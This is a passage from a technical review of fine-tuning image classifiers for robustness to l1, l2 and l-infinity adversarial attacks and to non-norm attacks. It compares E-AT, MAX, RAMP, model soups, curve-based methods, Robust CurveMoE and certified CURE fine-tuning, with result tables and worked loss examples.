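The perceptual model was trained with PAT, a method that limits perturbations by LPIPS, a distance meant to match how different two images look to a person. The model resists some attacks in each of the three norms, though it was trained on none of them. Its union accuracy before fine-tuning is 27.7%, against 5.0% for the l∞-robust ResNet-50, but after three epochs of fine-tuning it is 1.1 points below the ResNet-50. A high initial union accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of union accuracy after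 fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised the perceptual model's clean accuracy from 82.6% to 83.7%, but the l∞-robust network ended higher, at 86.2%.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned models are least robust to l1 attacks, and the best ResNet-50 starting model is the one trained on l2. Before fine-tuning, it has 14.0% robust accuracy against l1, while both l∞-robust networks have none. This fits a looser version of the explanation, in which the best starting model is the one most robust to the hardest threat. But the l2 network was trained at a radius of 3, and the tests use 2. Croce and Hein attribute the rise in all its robust accuracies during fine-tuning, even against l2, to this difference. Its lead over the better l∞-robust network after fine-tuning is also only half a point. They didn't include a starting model trained on l1, which would be a more direct test.

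The MNIST results don't test the explanation, because Croce and Hein fine-tuned only an l2-robust network. This network started with no l∞ robustness and reached 60.6% l∞ accuracy in five epochs. Its best run had a union accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 55.3% for the best SAT run from scratch and 54.4% for the best E-AT run from scratch. It is also unclear which norm is hardest on MNIST, since specialists do worst on l2 but the fine-tuned network does worst on l∞. A simpler reason for the good result may be that E-AT from scratch is weakest against l2 attacks, which this network already resists. Croce and Hein chose the larger training radii to preserve that resistance.

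Other properties of the starting model can outweigh the norm it was trained against. An l2-robust ResNet-50 trained with extra images reaches 46.0% on CIFAR-10, more than the l∞-robust ResNet-50 trained without them, although the l2-robust model also had extra images available during fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the transformer XCiT-S starts with only 2.7% l1 accuracy and still finishes 3.6 points above the l2-robust ResNet-50. Ngnawé and colleagues list as an open problem which properties of pretraining matter for later robustness. Until that is resolved, it makes sense to choose the strongest available architecture and training data first, and to use the norm to decide between otherwise similar models.

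## Can a model be moved from one norm to another single norm?

Someone who expects only one kind of attack can fine-tune a model on that attack alone, without trying to preserve robustness to the original one. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the l∞-robust WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 with l1 attacks for three epochs, which raised its accuracy against l1 attacks from 8.1% to 70.2%.

The l1 accuracy of 70.2% is 9.9 points above the previous record, which a small ResNet-18 had set without extra images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on l1 from scratch, also without extra images, reached 61.6%, so the extra images may explain more of the gap than the size of the network does. Croce and Hein had no WideResNet-70-16 trained on l1 from scratch, so it is unclear how close 70.2% is to the result of full training. They did have one for l2, and it reached an l2 accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 80.0% for the l∞-robust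 network after three epochs of l2 training.

### What each move gains and costs

The table shows results for models fine-tuned from one norm to another, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. A specialist is a network of the same architecture given a full training run on the new norm. An asterisk again marks extra training images.

| Network | Move | Accuracy, new norm | Specialist | Accuracy, old norm |
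| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16* | l∞ to l1 | 8.1 → 70.2 | none | 65.6 → 33.9 |
| | l∞ to l2 | 66.9 → 80.0 | 81.7 | 65.6 → 47.4 |
| | l2 to l1 | 34.6 → 68.9 | none | 81.7 → 75.7 |
| | l2 to l∞ | 43.1 → 58.5 | 65.6 | 81.7 → 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l1 to l2 | 64.8 → 69.8 | 68.7 | 60.3 → 39.7 |
| | l1 to l∞ | 22.0 → 44.2 | 48.1 | 60.3 → 25.4 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | l∞ to l1 | 2.7 → 33.9 | none | 41.7 → 25.2 |
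| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | l∞ to l1 | 0.0 → 27.4 | none | 29.8 → 18.0 |
| | l∞ to l2 | 17.7 → 41.5 | 40.5 | 29.8 → 25.5 |
| | l2 to l1 | 14.0 → 28.7 | none | 40.5 → 37.1 |
| | l2 to l∞ | 25.0 → 31.5 | 29.8 | 40.5 → 40.1 |

On CIFAR-10, l∞ is the hardest norm to move to. The two networks that switched to it end 7.1 and 3.9 points below the l∞ specialists, while those that switched to l2 end within two points of the l2 specialists or slightly above them. On ImageNet, however, one epoch of l∞ training takes the l2-robust ResNet-50 past the l∞ specialist, although its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

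Models lose the most accuracy in their original norm when they move between l1 and l∞. The WideResNet-70-16 loses almost half of its l∞ accuracy when it learns l1, and the ResNet-18 loses more than half of its l1 accuracy when it learns l∞. The WideResNet-70-16 may retain very little of its l∞ training. Its remaining l∞ accuracy is 33.9%, not far above the 30.7% of a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on l1.

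Fine-tuning preserves l2 robustness much better. Three epochs of fine-tuning on l1 alone even raise the l2 accuracy of the l∞-robust WideResNet-70-16 from 66.9% to 74.7%.

An l2-robust model is no better a starting point for fine-tuning to l1 than an l∞-robust one. The l2-robust WideResNet-70-16 starts with 26.5 points more l1 accuracy and finishes 1.3 points behind, which is probably noise. Croce and Hein call this surprising, because l2 is closer to l1 than l∞ is. On ImageNet, the l2-robust ResNet-50 starts 14 points ahead and finishes only 1.3 points ahead. A few epochs of fine-tuning seem to be enough to erase a large initial advantage in the new norm.

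Clean accuracy rises on one dataset and falls on the other. The l∞-robust WideResNet-70-16 goes from 90.7% to 92.4% with l1 training and to 92.8% with l2 training. XCiT-S drops from 72.8% to 65.8% with l1 training and to 71.5% with l2 training.

### One norm or all three?

Fine-tuning on a single norm makes sense only if it gains enough over E-AT, which covers all three norms in the same number of epochs. The two methods can be compared on two l∞-robust networks using Croce and Hein's results. For the networks fine-tuned on a single norm, the last column gives the lowest of the single-norm accuracies, which is an upper limit on accuracy against all three norms together.

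| Network | Fine-tuned on | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-70-16* | l1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 | at most 33.9 |
| | l2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 | at most 34.0 |
| | l1 and l∞ (E-AT) | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| XCiT-S | l1 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 | at most 25.2 |
| | l2 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 9.5 | at most 9.5 |
| | l1 and l∞ (E-AT) | 36.4 | 51.3 | 28.4 | 26.7 |

Specialising in l2 is hard to justify because it raises l2 accuracy by only 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, and lowers l1 accuracy by 19 to 24 points. Its one clear benefit on XCiT-S is clean accuracy, which is 3.5 points higher than with E-AT.

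Specialising in l1 gains much more, 11.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet. However, l∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 ends 20 points lower than with E-AT. The gap on ImageNet is 11 points, but union accuracy might not suffer much, since l1 is the weakest norm there. E-AT is the better choice unless the attacker is limited to l1.

### Averaging the weights of specialised models

A developer who has several specialised versions of a network can also combine them without training on several norms together. The simplest way is to average their weights one by one. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, build such averages, known as model soups, from networks that resist different norms:

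θ_soup = w_1 × θ_1 + w_2 × θ_2 + … + w_n × θ_n, where w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n = 1

Each θ_i is the full list of weights of one network, and w_i is that network's share. If a weight is 0.30 in the l∞ network and 0.50 in the l1 network, a soup with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 sets it to 0.38. The soup is a single network of the original size, so it classifies an image in one pass, whereas an ensemble has to run every member.

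Averaging networks' weights works only if weights in the same position play similar roles. Networks trained separately can have similar units in different positions, so averaging them can mix unrelated weights. Brief fine-tuning avoids this because all the specialised versions start from one robust network and stay close enough to it for their weights to correspond.

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues started with a WideResNet-28-10 trained on one norm for 200 epochs and fine-tuned copies of it on each of the other two norms for 10 epochs. When the l∞ network is mixed with its copy fine-tuned on l1, increasing the copy's share gradually lowers l∞ accuracy and raises l1 accuracy. For the closer pairs, l2 with l1 and l2 with l∞, some mixtures beat both of the networks they came from.

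They then mixed all three versions, trying every combination of shares in steps of 0.2. The best soup reached 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for a network fine-tuned with MAX. It contained only the l∞ and l1 versions, which agrees with the reasoning behind E-AT. With just l1 and l∞ as targets, MAX and SAT also did better than any soup, while for the closer pairs, soups performed similarly to MAX and SAT.

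Soups are therefore a poor way to reach the highest union accuracy, but they let a developer choose the balance between norms after training. To get more l1 robustness from SAT, a developer has to change the sampling odds and fine-tune again. With a soup, the developer changes each model's share of the mixture, although each new mixture must still be tested against attacks to measure its robustness. If a new attack appears, the developer can fine-tune one more version and add it to the mixture.

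The shares can also be negative. Croce and colleagues mixed the weights of an l∞-robust network with those of its l2 version to find the mix with the highest l∞ accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the best share for the original network was 0.9, so a little of the l2 version helped against l∞ attacks. On ImageNet the best share was above 1. A share of 1.2, for example, leaves −0.2 for the l2 version, which moves every weight away from its value there. A weight of 0.30 in the original and 0.20 in the l2 version would become 0.32.

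Croce and colleagues also tested soups on natural changes to images, such as blur or sketches in place of photographs. They mixed the l∞, l2, l1 and ordinary versions of a vision transformer in 460 combinations, then selected the best soup for each of eight test sets using about 1,000 labelled images from that set. The selected soups averaged 64.2% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the best baseline, AdvProp. Most of that lead comes from one set, whose images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For this set, they selected the soup on the same 1,280 images they used to score it. Over the other seven sets, the lead is only 0.7 points. A single soup for all eight sets averaged 59.5%, slightly below AdvProp.

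### Curves between specialised models

A soup of two networks lies on the straight line between their weights. A curve can go around regions where the mixtures are bad, which makes it possible to connect networks that did not start from the same one. The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² × θ_1 + 2t(1 − t) × θ + t² × θ_2

The curve gives the first network at t = 0, the second at t = 1, and another complete network at every value in between. Training keeps the two endpoints fixed and adjusts only θ, which determines how the curve bends.

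Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, first trained such a curve on clean images between separately trained l∞ and l2 networks. The networks along it had little robustness to either norm, although both endpoints were robust to their own. They then drew a random t for each batch, attacked the network at that point with MSD and updated the bend. The best network on this curve had 48.2% accuracy under the worse of l∞ and l2 attacks, compared with 45.9% for ordinary MSD training. (Their l2 radius was 1, twice the standard one.)

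The endpoints of the curves don't need full training. To cover all three norms, Wang, Li and Liu used a longer procedure with two rounds of curves. Union accuracy was 42.0% when they made the l1 and l2 endpoints by fine-tuning an l∞ network for five epochs, and 41.5% when they trained the endpoints separately. They measured both figures with PGD, not AutoAttack.

*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, by Wang, Li and Hero (2024), simplifies this into a method called ERMC. It fine-tunes a copy of an l∞-robust network on l1 for ten epochs, then trains a curve between the two networks for 50 more. On CIFAR-10, the best single network on the curve reached 41.9% union accuracy under PGD, a small gain over E-AT's 41.1% for the 50 extra epochs.

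Averaging the outputs of five networks from the curve raised the figure to 51.4%. This is an overestimate, because the same ensemble's l∞ accuracy under AutoAttack is only 49.3%. The ensemble still seems clearly better than a single network, but it requires five passes per image.

### Robust CurveMoE

The mixture of experts in *Robust CurveMoE*, which Zhang and Wang published in August 2026, uses several networks from a curve without running all of them. They build it in five steps:

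1. Train one network on l1 and another on l∞, then train a curve between them with MSD.
2. Keep the points on the curve whose accuracy under their worst norm is within two percentage points of the best.
3. From these, select the four networks with the highest clean, l1, l2 and l∞ accuracy.
4. Find the three layers that respond most strongly to attacks, and take four versions of each (the experts) from the selected networks. All other layers are shared.
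5. Add a router before each set of experts, which sends every image to one of the four, and fine-tune the routers and experts together.

The experiments used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100. All figures are averages in percent under AutoAttack.

| Data | Method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 24.9 | 15.2 |
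| | ERMC | 55.7 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 19.7 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.9 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| | ERMC | 67.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 42.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |

Robust CurveMoE leads in every column. Using experts in five layers instead of three raises its union accuracy further, to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and 42.9% on ImageNet-100. The high l1 figures on ImageNet-100 are partly due to the small radius of 75, less than a third of the 255 that Croce and Hein use for ImageNet.

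This is not fast fine-tuning, since it takes 400 epochs on CIFAR-100: 150 for each endpoint, 50 for the curve and 50 for the finished mixture. On ImageNet-100 the total is 100. Endpoints made by brief fine-tuning might work as well, given the earlier results with curves, but Zhang and Wang don't test them. They save time on the curve by updating only the 30% of its weights with the largest initial gradients. This cuts curve training time by about 36% and lowers average accuracy along the curve by less than one point.

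Attackers can also target the router. Zhang and Wang built an l∞ attack that pushes images towards the l1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, lower than the union accuracies in the table. These figures appear to describe the whole model. If so, its true union accuracy can't be higher than they are, which removes its lead over MSD and ERMC on CIFAR-100 and shrinks its lead over ERMC on ImageNet-100 to 0.7 points.

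The limit in step 2 matters because a developer who tests only with AutoAttack could otherwise pick a more vulnerable model. When Zhang and Wang allowed points up to ten percentage points below the best, l∞ accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under AutoAttack but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the targeted attack.

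## Can the original robustness be kept while the new one is learned?

On current evidence, only a small part of the original robustness can be kept while the new one is learned. RAMP, which Jiang and Singh designed for this problem, keeps 0.3 to 1.5 points more l∞ accuracy than E-AT on most CIFAR-10 networks, but less on ImageNet. It still raises union accuracy on every network they tested.

Jiang and Singh began by observing that fine-tuning damages the original robustness early. An l∞-robust CIFAR-10 network lost much of its l∞ robustness after one epoch of either l1 attacks alone or E-AT, even though E-AT uses l∞ attacks in more than a third of its batches. With RAMP, the network kept 14% more union robustness than with E-AT and 28% more than with l1 attacks alone. Those gaps were measured on training images after the epoch with the highest learning rate. On test images after all three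 epochs, RAMP's lead over E-AT on a ResNet-18 is less than one point.

### Choosing two norms

RAMP trains on the two hardest norms, meaning those whose specialist models do worst against attacks in their own norm. At the standard CIFAR-10 radii, these are l∞ and l1. If the l∞ radius shrinks to 2/255, the pair becomes l1 and l2.

In the first version of the paper, Jiang and Singh also use this ranking to pick the starting network, which should be the one trained on the hardest norm. Their results at the standard radii support this, as RAMP reaches a union accuracy of 42.9% when it starts from an l∞-robust ResNet-18, 41.5% from an l1-robust one and 39.4% from an l2-robust one.

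The rule needs an adversarially trained network for every norm. Published ones exist for the usual radii, but for unusual radii someone has to train them first.

### The loss

For every image in a batch, RAMP makes two perturbed versions with APGD, one under the old norm and one under the new. The loss has two parts:

loss = L_max + λ × L_KL

L_max = the average over all images of the larger of the two cross-entropy losses

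L_KL = the average over images still correct under the old attack of [ the sum over classes j of p_old(j) × ln( p_old(j) / p_new(j) ) ]

Here p_old and p_new are the network's class probabilities for the two versions of the image. L_max is the MAX method with two norms instead of three. L_KL uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

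Suppose the image shows a cat, the old attack is l∞, the new one is l1, and there are only three classes. The probabilities are made up.

| Class | Under l∞ | Under l1 | Contribution to the KL term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.66 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.25 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.41 |

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability for "cat", which gives 0.51 under l∞ and 1.61 under l1. L_max is the larger of the two. With λ = 0.5, the value used for fine-tuning, the loss for this image alone is 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.41, about 1.81. If training moves the l1 output to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the KL term drops from 0.41 to 0.02.

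If the network had classified the cat as a dog under l∞ as well, L_KL would have excluded the image, because matching that output would reinforce a mistake. L_KL averages only over the images it includes, so when half the batch is excluded, each remaining image counts twice as much relative to L_max.

The KL term rewards agreement between the two outputs, whether or not they are good. An l1 output of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would be better than the l∞ output, yet its penalty is 0.36, nearly as large as for the wrong answer in the table. The term would also shrink if the l∞ output got worse and moved toward the l1 output, though the intention is to move the l1 output. This may partly explain why clean accuracy falls as λ grows.

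### Mixing in ordinary training

RAMP's other component, gradient projection, is meant to recover clean accuracy. From the same weights, it runs one epoch of ordinary training and one epoch of adversarial training, and records how each changes the weights. It then combines the two changes layer by layer:

c = the cosine of the angle between the ordinary change g_n and the adversarial change g_a

kept part = c × g_n if c is positive, otherwise 0

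new weights = old weights + β × kept part + (1 − β) × g_a

Suppose a layer has two weights, and its adversarial change is (2, 0) and its ordinary change is (3, 4). The cosine between the changes is 0.6, so the kept part of the ordinary change is 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4). With β = 0.5, the weights move by the average of the adversarial change and this kept part, which is (1.9, 1.2). If the two changes had pointed in opposing directions, the weights would have moved by only half the adversarial change.

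Jiang and Singh support this with a theorem. With limited training data, the adversarial change is a noisy estimate of the one that unlimited data would give, and mixing in the ordinary change reduces the noise but adds some bias. They estimated both effects while training a ResNet-18, and the noise reduction was larger than the added bias at every epoch they list. However, the proof assumes a true projection, which would keep (0.72, 0.96) in the example above. The method's formula matches a true projection only if both changes have the same length.

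In a test on l∞ alone with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient projection raised l∞ accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

The fine-tuning results probably don't use the projection. The published fine-tuning algorithm has no projection step, and Jiang and Singh give a value of β only for training from scratch. But they define the full RAMP framework as both components together and describe it as suitable for fine-tuning. On ImageNet, using the projection would make little difference, since a one-epoch run could apply it only once.

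### Results against E-AT

Jiang and Singh fine-tuned seven l∞-robust networks with both methods, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table gives the union accuracy for their rerun of E-AT and for RAMP. The other columns give RAMP's result minus E-AT's, in points. An asterisk marks networks trained with extra images.

| Data | Network | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
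| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16* | +1.0 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.1 | 51.6 → 53.3 |
| | WideResNet-34-20 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.6 | 45.1 → 46.9 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (2019)* | −0.1 | +4.1 | +0.1 | +2.4 | 47.9 → 52.7 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (2020)* | −0.4 | +1.5 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 50.5 → 52.9 |
| | ResNet-50 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +1.2 | 41.6 → 43.3 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | −2.4 | −2.4 | −1.6 | +6.2 | 23.4 → 29.1 |
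| | ResNet-50 (2019) | −2.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 | +3.6 | 17.8 → 20.9 |

On the WideResNet-70-16, union accuracy is 1.7 points higher with RAMP than with E-AT, although no single robust accuracy rises by more than 0.3. The gain comes from fewer images failing under only one of the attacks. Union accuracy is 2.8 points below the lowest single-norm accuracy with E-AT and 1.4 points below it with RAMP. This gap also shrinks by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the other CIFAR-10 networks. A smaller gap is expected, because RAMP includes a term that rewards agreement between the two outputs.

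It saves little of the original robustness, though. The WideResNet-70-16 starts with 65.6% l∞ accuracy and ends with 54.7%, against 54.4% for E-AT.

The 4.8-point gain on the 2019 WideResNet-28-10 may be unreliable, because the RAMP runs for this network and the 2020 one may have started from the same weights by mistake. After RAMP, the two networks' accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, although the 2020 network starts 3.8 points ahead on l∞ and is still 2.6 points ahead after E-AT. In the first version of the paper, which used λ = 1.5 and only 1,000 test images, the 2019 network's union accuracy with RAMP was just 49.1%. No other network's union accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points between versions. Without the 2019 network, the gains on CIFAR-10 are 1.7 to 2.4 points.

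RAMP's ImageNet gains over E-AT depend on which E-AT results are used as the baseline. The first version of the RAMP paper used Croce and Hein's published figures, which are higher than those from the rerun. Against the published figures, RAMP led by 3.0 points on XCiT-S and by only 0.2 on the ResNet-50. RAMP's final result for that ResNet-50, 20.9%, is below the 21.7% that Croce and Hein reported for E-AT, although the tests were not identical.

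### Which attacks make RAMP worthwhile?

On ImageNet, RAMP trades some of the original l∞ robustness for higher union accuracy. The network is least robust to l1 attacks, so L_max probably selects the l1 version of most images and the network trains on l∞ less often. XCiT-S loses 6.0 points of its original l∞ accuracy with RAMP and 3.6 with E-AT. Its l1 accuracy rises from 23.8% to 30.0%, and its union accuracy rises by almost as much.

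Whether this is an improvement depends on how many images are attacked and with which norm. If every image is attacked with either l1 or l∞, XCiT-S classifies more images correctly with RAMP than with E-AT when at least about 28% of the attacks use l1. If only some images are attacked, each with whichever norm is most damaging, RAMP is more accurate when at least about 30% of the images are attacked, and E-AT is more accurate below that.

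Those shares count every error equally. If an attacker can retry until one attempt succeeds, the untouched images matter less, and union accuracy is the right measure.

### What does the KL term add?

E-AT is a weak baseline for judging the KL term because RAMP both adds that term and trains on the stronger of two attacks for each image. MAX already trains on the stronger attack, so it is a better baseline. The table shows four ways of fine-tuning the l∞-robust ResNet-18 for three epochs. The MAX and E-AT figures are from Croce and Hein.

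| Method | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| RAMP, λ = 0.5 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 42.9 |
| RAMP, λ = 1.5 | 81.1 | 45.4 | 66.1 | 47.2 | 43.1 |

RAMP beats MAX by less than a point, and part of that gap could come from its stronger training attacks, since MAX used the older PGD and SLIDE. Tripling λ changes union accuracy by 0.2 points. Jiang and Singh varied λ from 0.1 to 5, so none of these runs removes the term it weights. They also replaced the KL divergence with two other measures of disagreement. Union accuracy was 43.5% with mean squared error and 42.9% with cosine similarity, and clean accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

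RAMP's lead over MAX is also small at other radii. With an l∞ radius of 2/255, fine-tuning gives a union accuracy of 57.9% with E-AT, 60.0% with MAX and 60.1% with RAMP. At an l2 radius of 1.5, RAMP leads MAX by 0.3 points. Most of RAMP's advantage over E-AT on small networks therefore seems to come from training on the stronger attack, not from pairing the outputs. Pairing might help the large CIFAR-10 networks more, since the overlap improves there, but Jiang and Singh didn't run MAX on them. RAMP's practical advantage over MAX is that it needs two attacks per image instead of three.

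A longer run helps RAMP more than E-AT:

| Epochs | Clean, E-AT | Clean, RAMP | Union, E-AT | Union, RAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 42.8 | 44.6 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 43.2 | 44.9 |

E-AT levels off after five epochs, while RAMP gains another 1.3 points. After fifteen epochs of fine-tuning, RAMP matches the 44.6% it reaches in eighty epochs from scratch, and its clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher. The three-epoch results therefore understate what RAMP can achieve with longer fine-tuning.

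### A penalty on correlated weights

*S2O*, from March 2026, adds a different penalty to RAMP. It starts from a theoretical bound on how much worse a robust network does on new images than on its training images. The bound is tighter when the network's weights, treated as random variables, are less correlated.

Computing those correlations directly would take terabytes of memory for a wide layer, so the method estimates them from the signals entering the last layer:

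1. For each image, multiply every pair of these signals, and average the products over the batch.
2. Invert the resulting matrix and rescale it so that every entry on the diagonal is 1.
3. Square all the entries and add them up. The diagonal is fixed, so only the correlations can change this sum.
4. Do this for the clean images and for the attacked ones, and add both sums to the loss with a weight of 0.3.

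On a ResNet-18 with an l∞ radius of 2/255, the penalty raises RAMP's union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% and its clean accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%. With an l2 radius of 1.5, union accuracy rises from 37.1% to 37.5%. No robust accuracy falls in either case, so the penalty avoids the usual trade-off between norms. But the gains are small, given that union accuracy has a spread of 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs when RAMP trains from scratch at the standard radii.

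The RAMP figures in this comparison come from training from scratch, so the benefit for multi-norm fine-tuning is unknown. The closest evidence is a five-epoch run on an l∞-robust WideResNet-28-10, which raised l∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.0% to 61.4%. Five more epochs without the penalty might have produced the same gain.

### Fine-tuning with a proof

Jiang and colleagues apply the same ideas to certified training, which aims for provable robustness. Their CURE methods include one for fine-tuning, CURE-Finetune.

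The proof replaces each pixel value with the interval an attacker can reach, then calculates the interval each layer can produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. The intervals grow at every layer, so the proof almost never succeeds for an ordinary network. Certified training penalises the amount by which the wrong classes' highest possible scores exceed the correct class's lowest possible score.

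CURE-Finetune starts from a network certified for l∞ and trains it on l2 and l∞. Its loss has the same form as RAMP's. One part uses the worse of the two norms for each image, and the other is a KL term on the gaps between the score limits, applied only to images that already pass under l∞. Fine-tuning takes a fifth of the epochs that CURE needs to train from scratch. The table gives certified accuracies in percent.

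| Data | Accuracy | l∞ only | CURE-Finetune | CURE-Scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 51.8 | 40.2 | 49.5 |
| | l∞ | 36.3 | 30.2 | 34.2 |
| | l2 | 6.0 | 30.8 | 28.1 |
| | l1 | 3.8 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| | Union | 3.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| MNIST | Clean | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| | l∞ | 92.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| | l2 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| | l1 | 38.9 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| | Union | 38.5 | 63.2 | 70.5 |
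| TinyImageNet | Clean | 28.3 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| | l∞ | 19.4 | 21.2 | 23.5 |
| | l2 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 26.5 |
| | l1 | 12.9 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| | Union | 12.9 | 16.6 | 22.4 |

(The 25.8% and 10.6% given earlier for CURE on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet come from the abstract and are gains over l∞-only training, in percentage points. The best union accuracies themselves are 29.3% and 23.5%, the latter from a simpler variant that gives half of each batch to each norm.)

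On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning has the best union accuracy but loses 6.1 points of certified l∞ accuracy and 11.6 points of clean accuracy. Training from scratch loses far less of both, and its union accuracy is only 3.0 points lower. On the other two datasets, training from scratch has clearly better union accuracy. The main advantage of certified fine-tuning is therefore its shorter training run.

The KL term matters more here than in RAMP. Without it, a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch on the worse of the two norms has 16.8% certified union accuracy. Adding the term raises this to 23.6%, and gradient projection brings it to 26.3%, while l∞ accuracy stays at about 34%. A likely reason is that the l∞ limits are usually the worse ones, so the network gets little l2 training until the KL term includes both norms.

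The certificates cover a much smaller l1 threat than the attack-based tests do. On CIFAR-10, the certified l1 radius is 1 instead of the standard 12, while the l∞ and l2 radii are the usual 8/255 and 0.5. CURE doesn't train on l1 because the available l1 proofs give looser bounds and take more computation.

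## Does it work for attacks outside the Lp norms, and for many attacks?

Brief fine-tuning can teach a network to resist attacks that warp an image, shift its colours or cover it with artificial snow. But robustness to earlier attacks is harder to keep than with the Lp norms, and each update has to include those attacks too. After three updates on CIFAR-10, a network had 2.5% union accuracy when each update used only the newest attack, and 29% to 36% when the updates also used the older ones.

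### Attacks that no norm describes well

StAdv moves pixels instead of changing their colours. It shifts every pixel slightly, keeps the shifts of neighbouring pixels similar, and uses the gradient to find shifts that raise the loss. ReColor changes colours by one rule for the whole picture, so every pixel of a particular green becomes the same slightly different green. ImageNet-UA is a suite of test attacks that simulate weather, textures and digital faults, such as snow, wood grain, pixelation, elastic stretching, JPEG compression and Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes). These attacks adjust details such as the snowflakes or the grain to mislead a particular network, rather than generating them at random.

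The training loop stays the same, except that the attack step now searches over shifts, colour rules or snowflakes instead of separate pixel values.

The geometric argument for leaving l2 out of training gives no guarantee for attacks outside the Lp norms. If a CIFAR-10 image has a straight vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge by half a pixel turns one column of 32 pixels grey, which changes 96 colour values by 0.5 each. A person would hardly notice, but the change is 16 times the standard l∞ radius, four times the l1 radius and almost ten times the l2 radius. It is far outside the convex hull of the l1 and l∞ balls, so even a linear classifier that withstands l1 and l∞ attacks could misclassify the changed image.

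ReColor stays closer to the l∞ ball than StAdv does. Dai and colleagues set its limit to 0.06 in their tests, about twice the l∞ radius. Their WideResNet-28-10 trained on l∞ attacks alone kept 62.5% accuracy under ReColor but only 14.9% under StAdv. The same architecture trained on l2 attacks alone kept 44.9% under ReColor and 2.1% under StAdv.

### Four attacks, one after another

Continual robust training assumes that the defender knows one attack at first and learns of others after the model is in use. Dai and colleagues define success with two limits on the union loss over all known attacks. The loss must normally stay below the stricter limit, but for a grace period after a new attack appears, it only has to stay below the looser one. The defender has to finish updating the model within that period.

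They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 trained on l2 attacks for 100 epochs. They then introduced StAdv, l∞ and ReColor attacks, in that order. Each update ran for ten epochs and started from the network produced by the previous one. The learning rate was 0.001, a tenth or less of Croce and Hein's starting rates.

The table compares three ways of choosing the attack. Error-proportional sampling is the E-AT rule, extended to any number of attacks. Each figure is the percentage union accuracy over the attacks known by then. The last column shows the result after the third update for runs with 25 epochs per update.

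| Training | After StAdv | After l∞ | After ReColor | After ReColor, 25 epochs each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest attack only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Error-proportional sampling | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| MAX | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| MAX, from scratch each time | 51.7 | 35.3 | 37.4 | |

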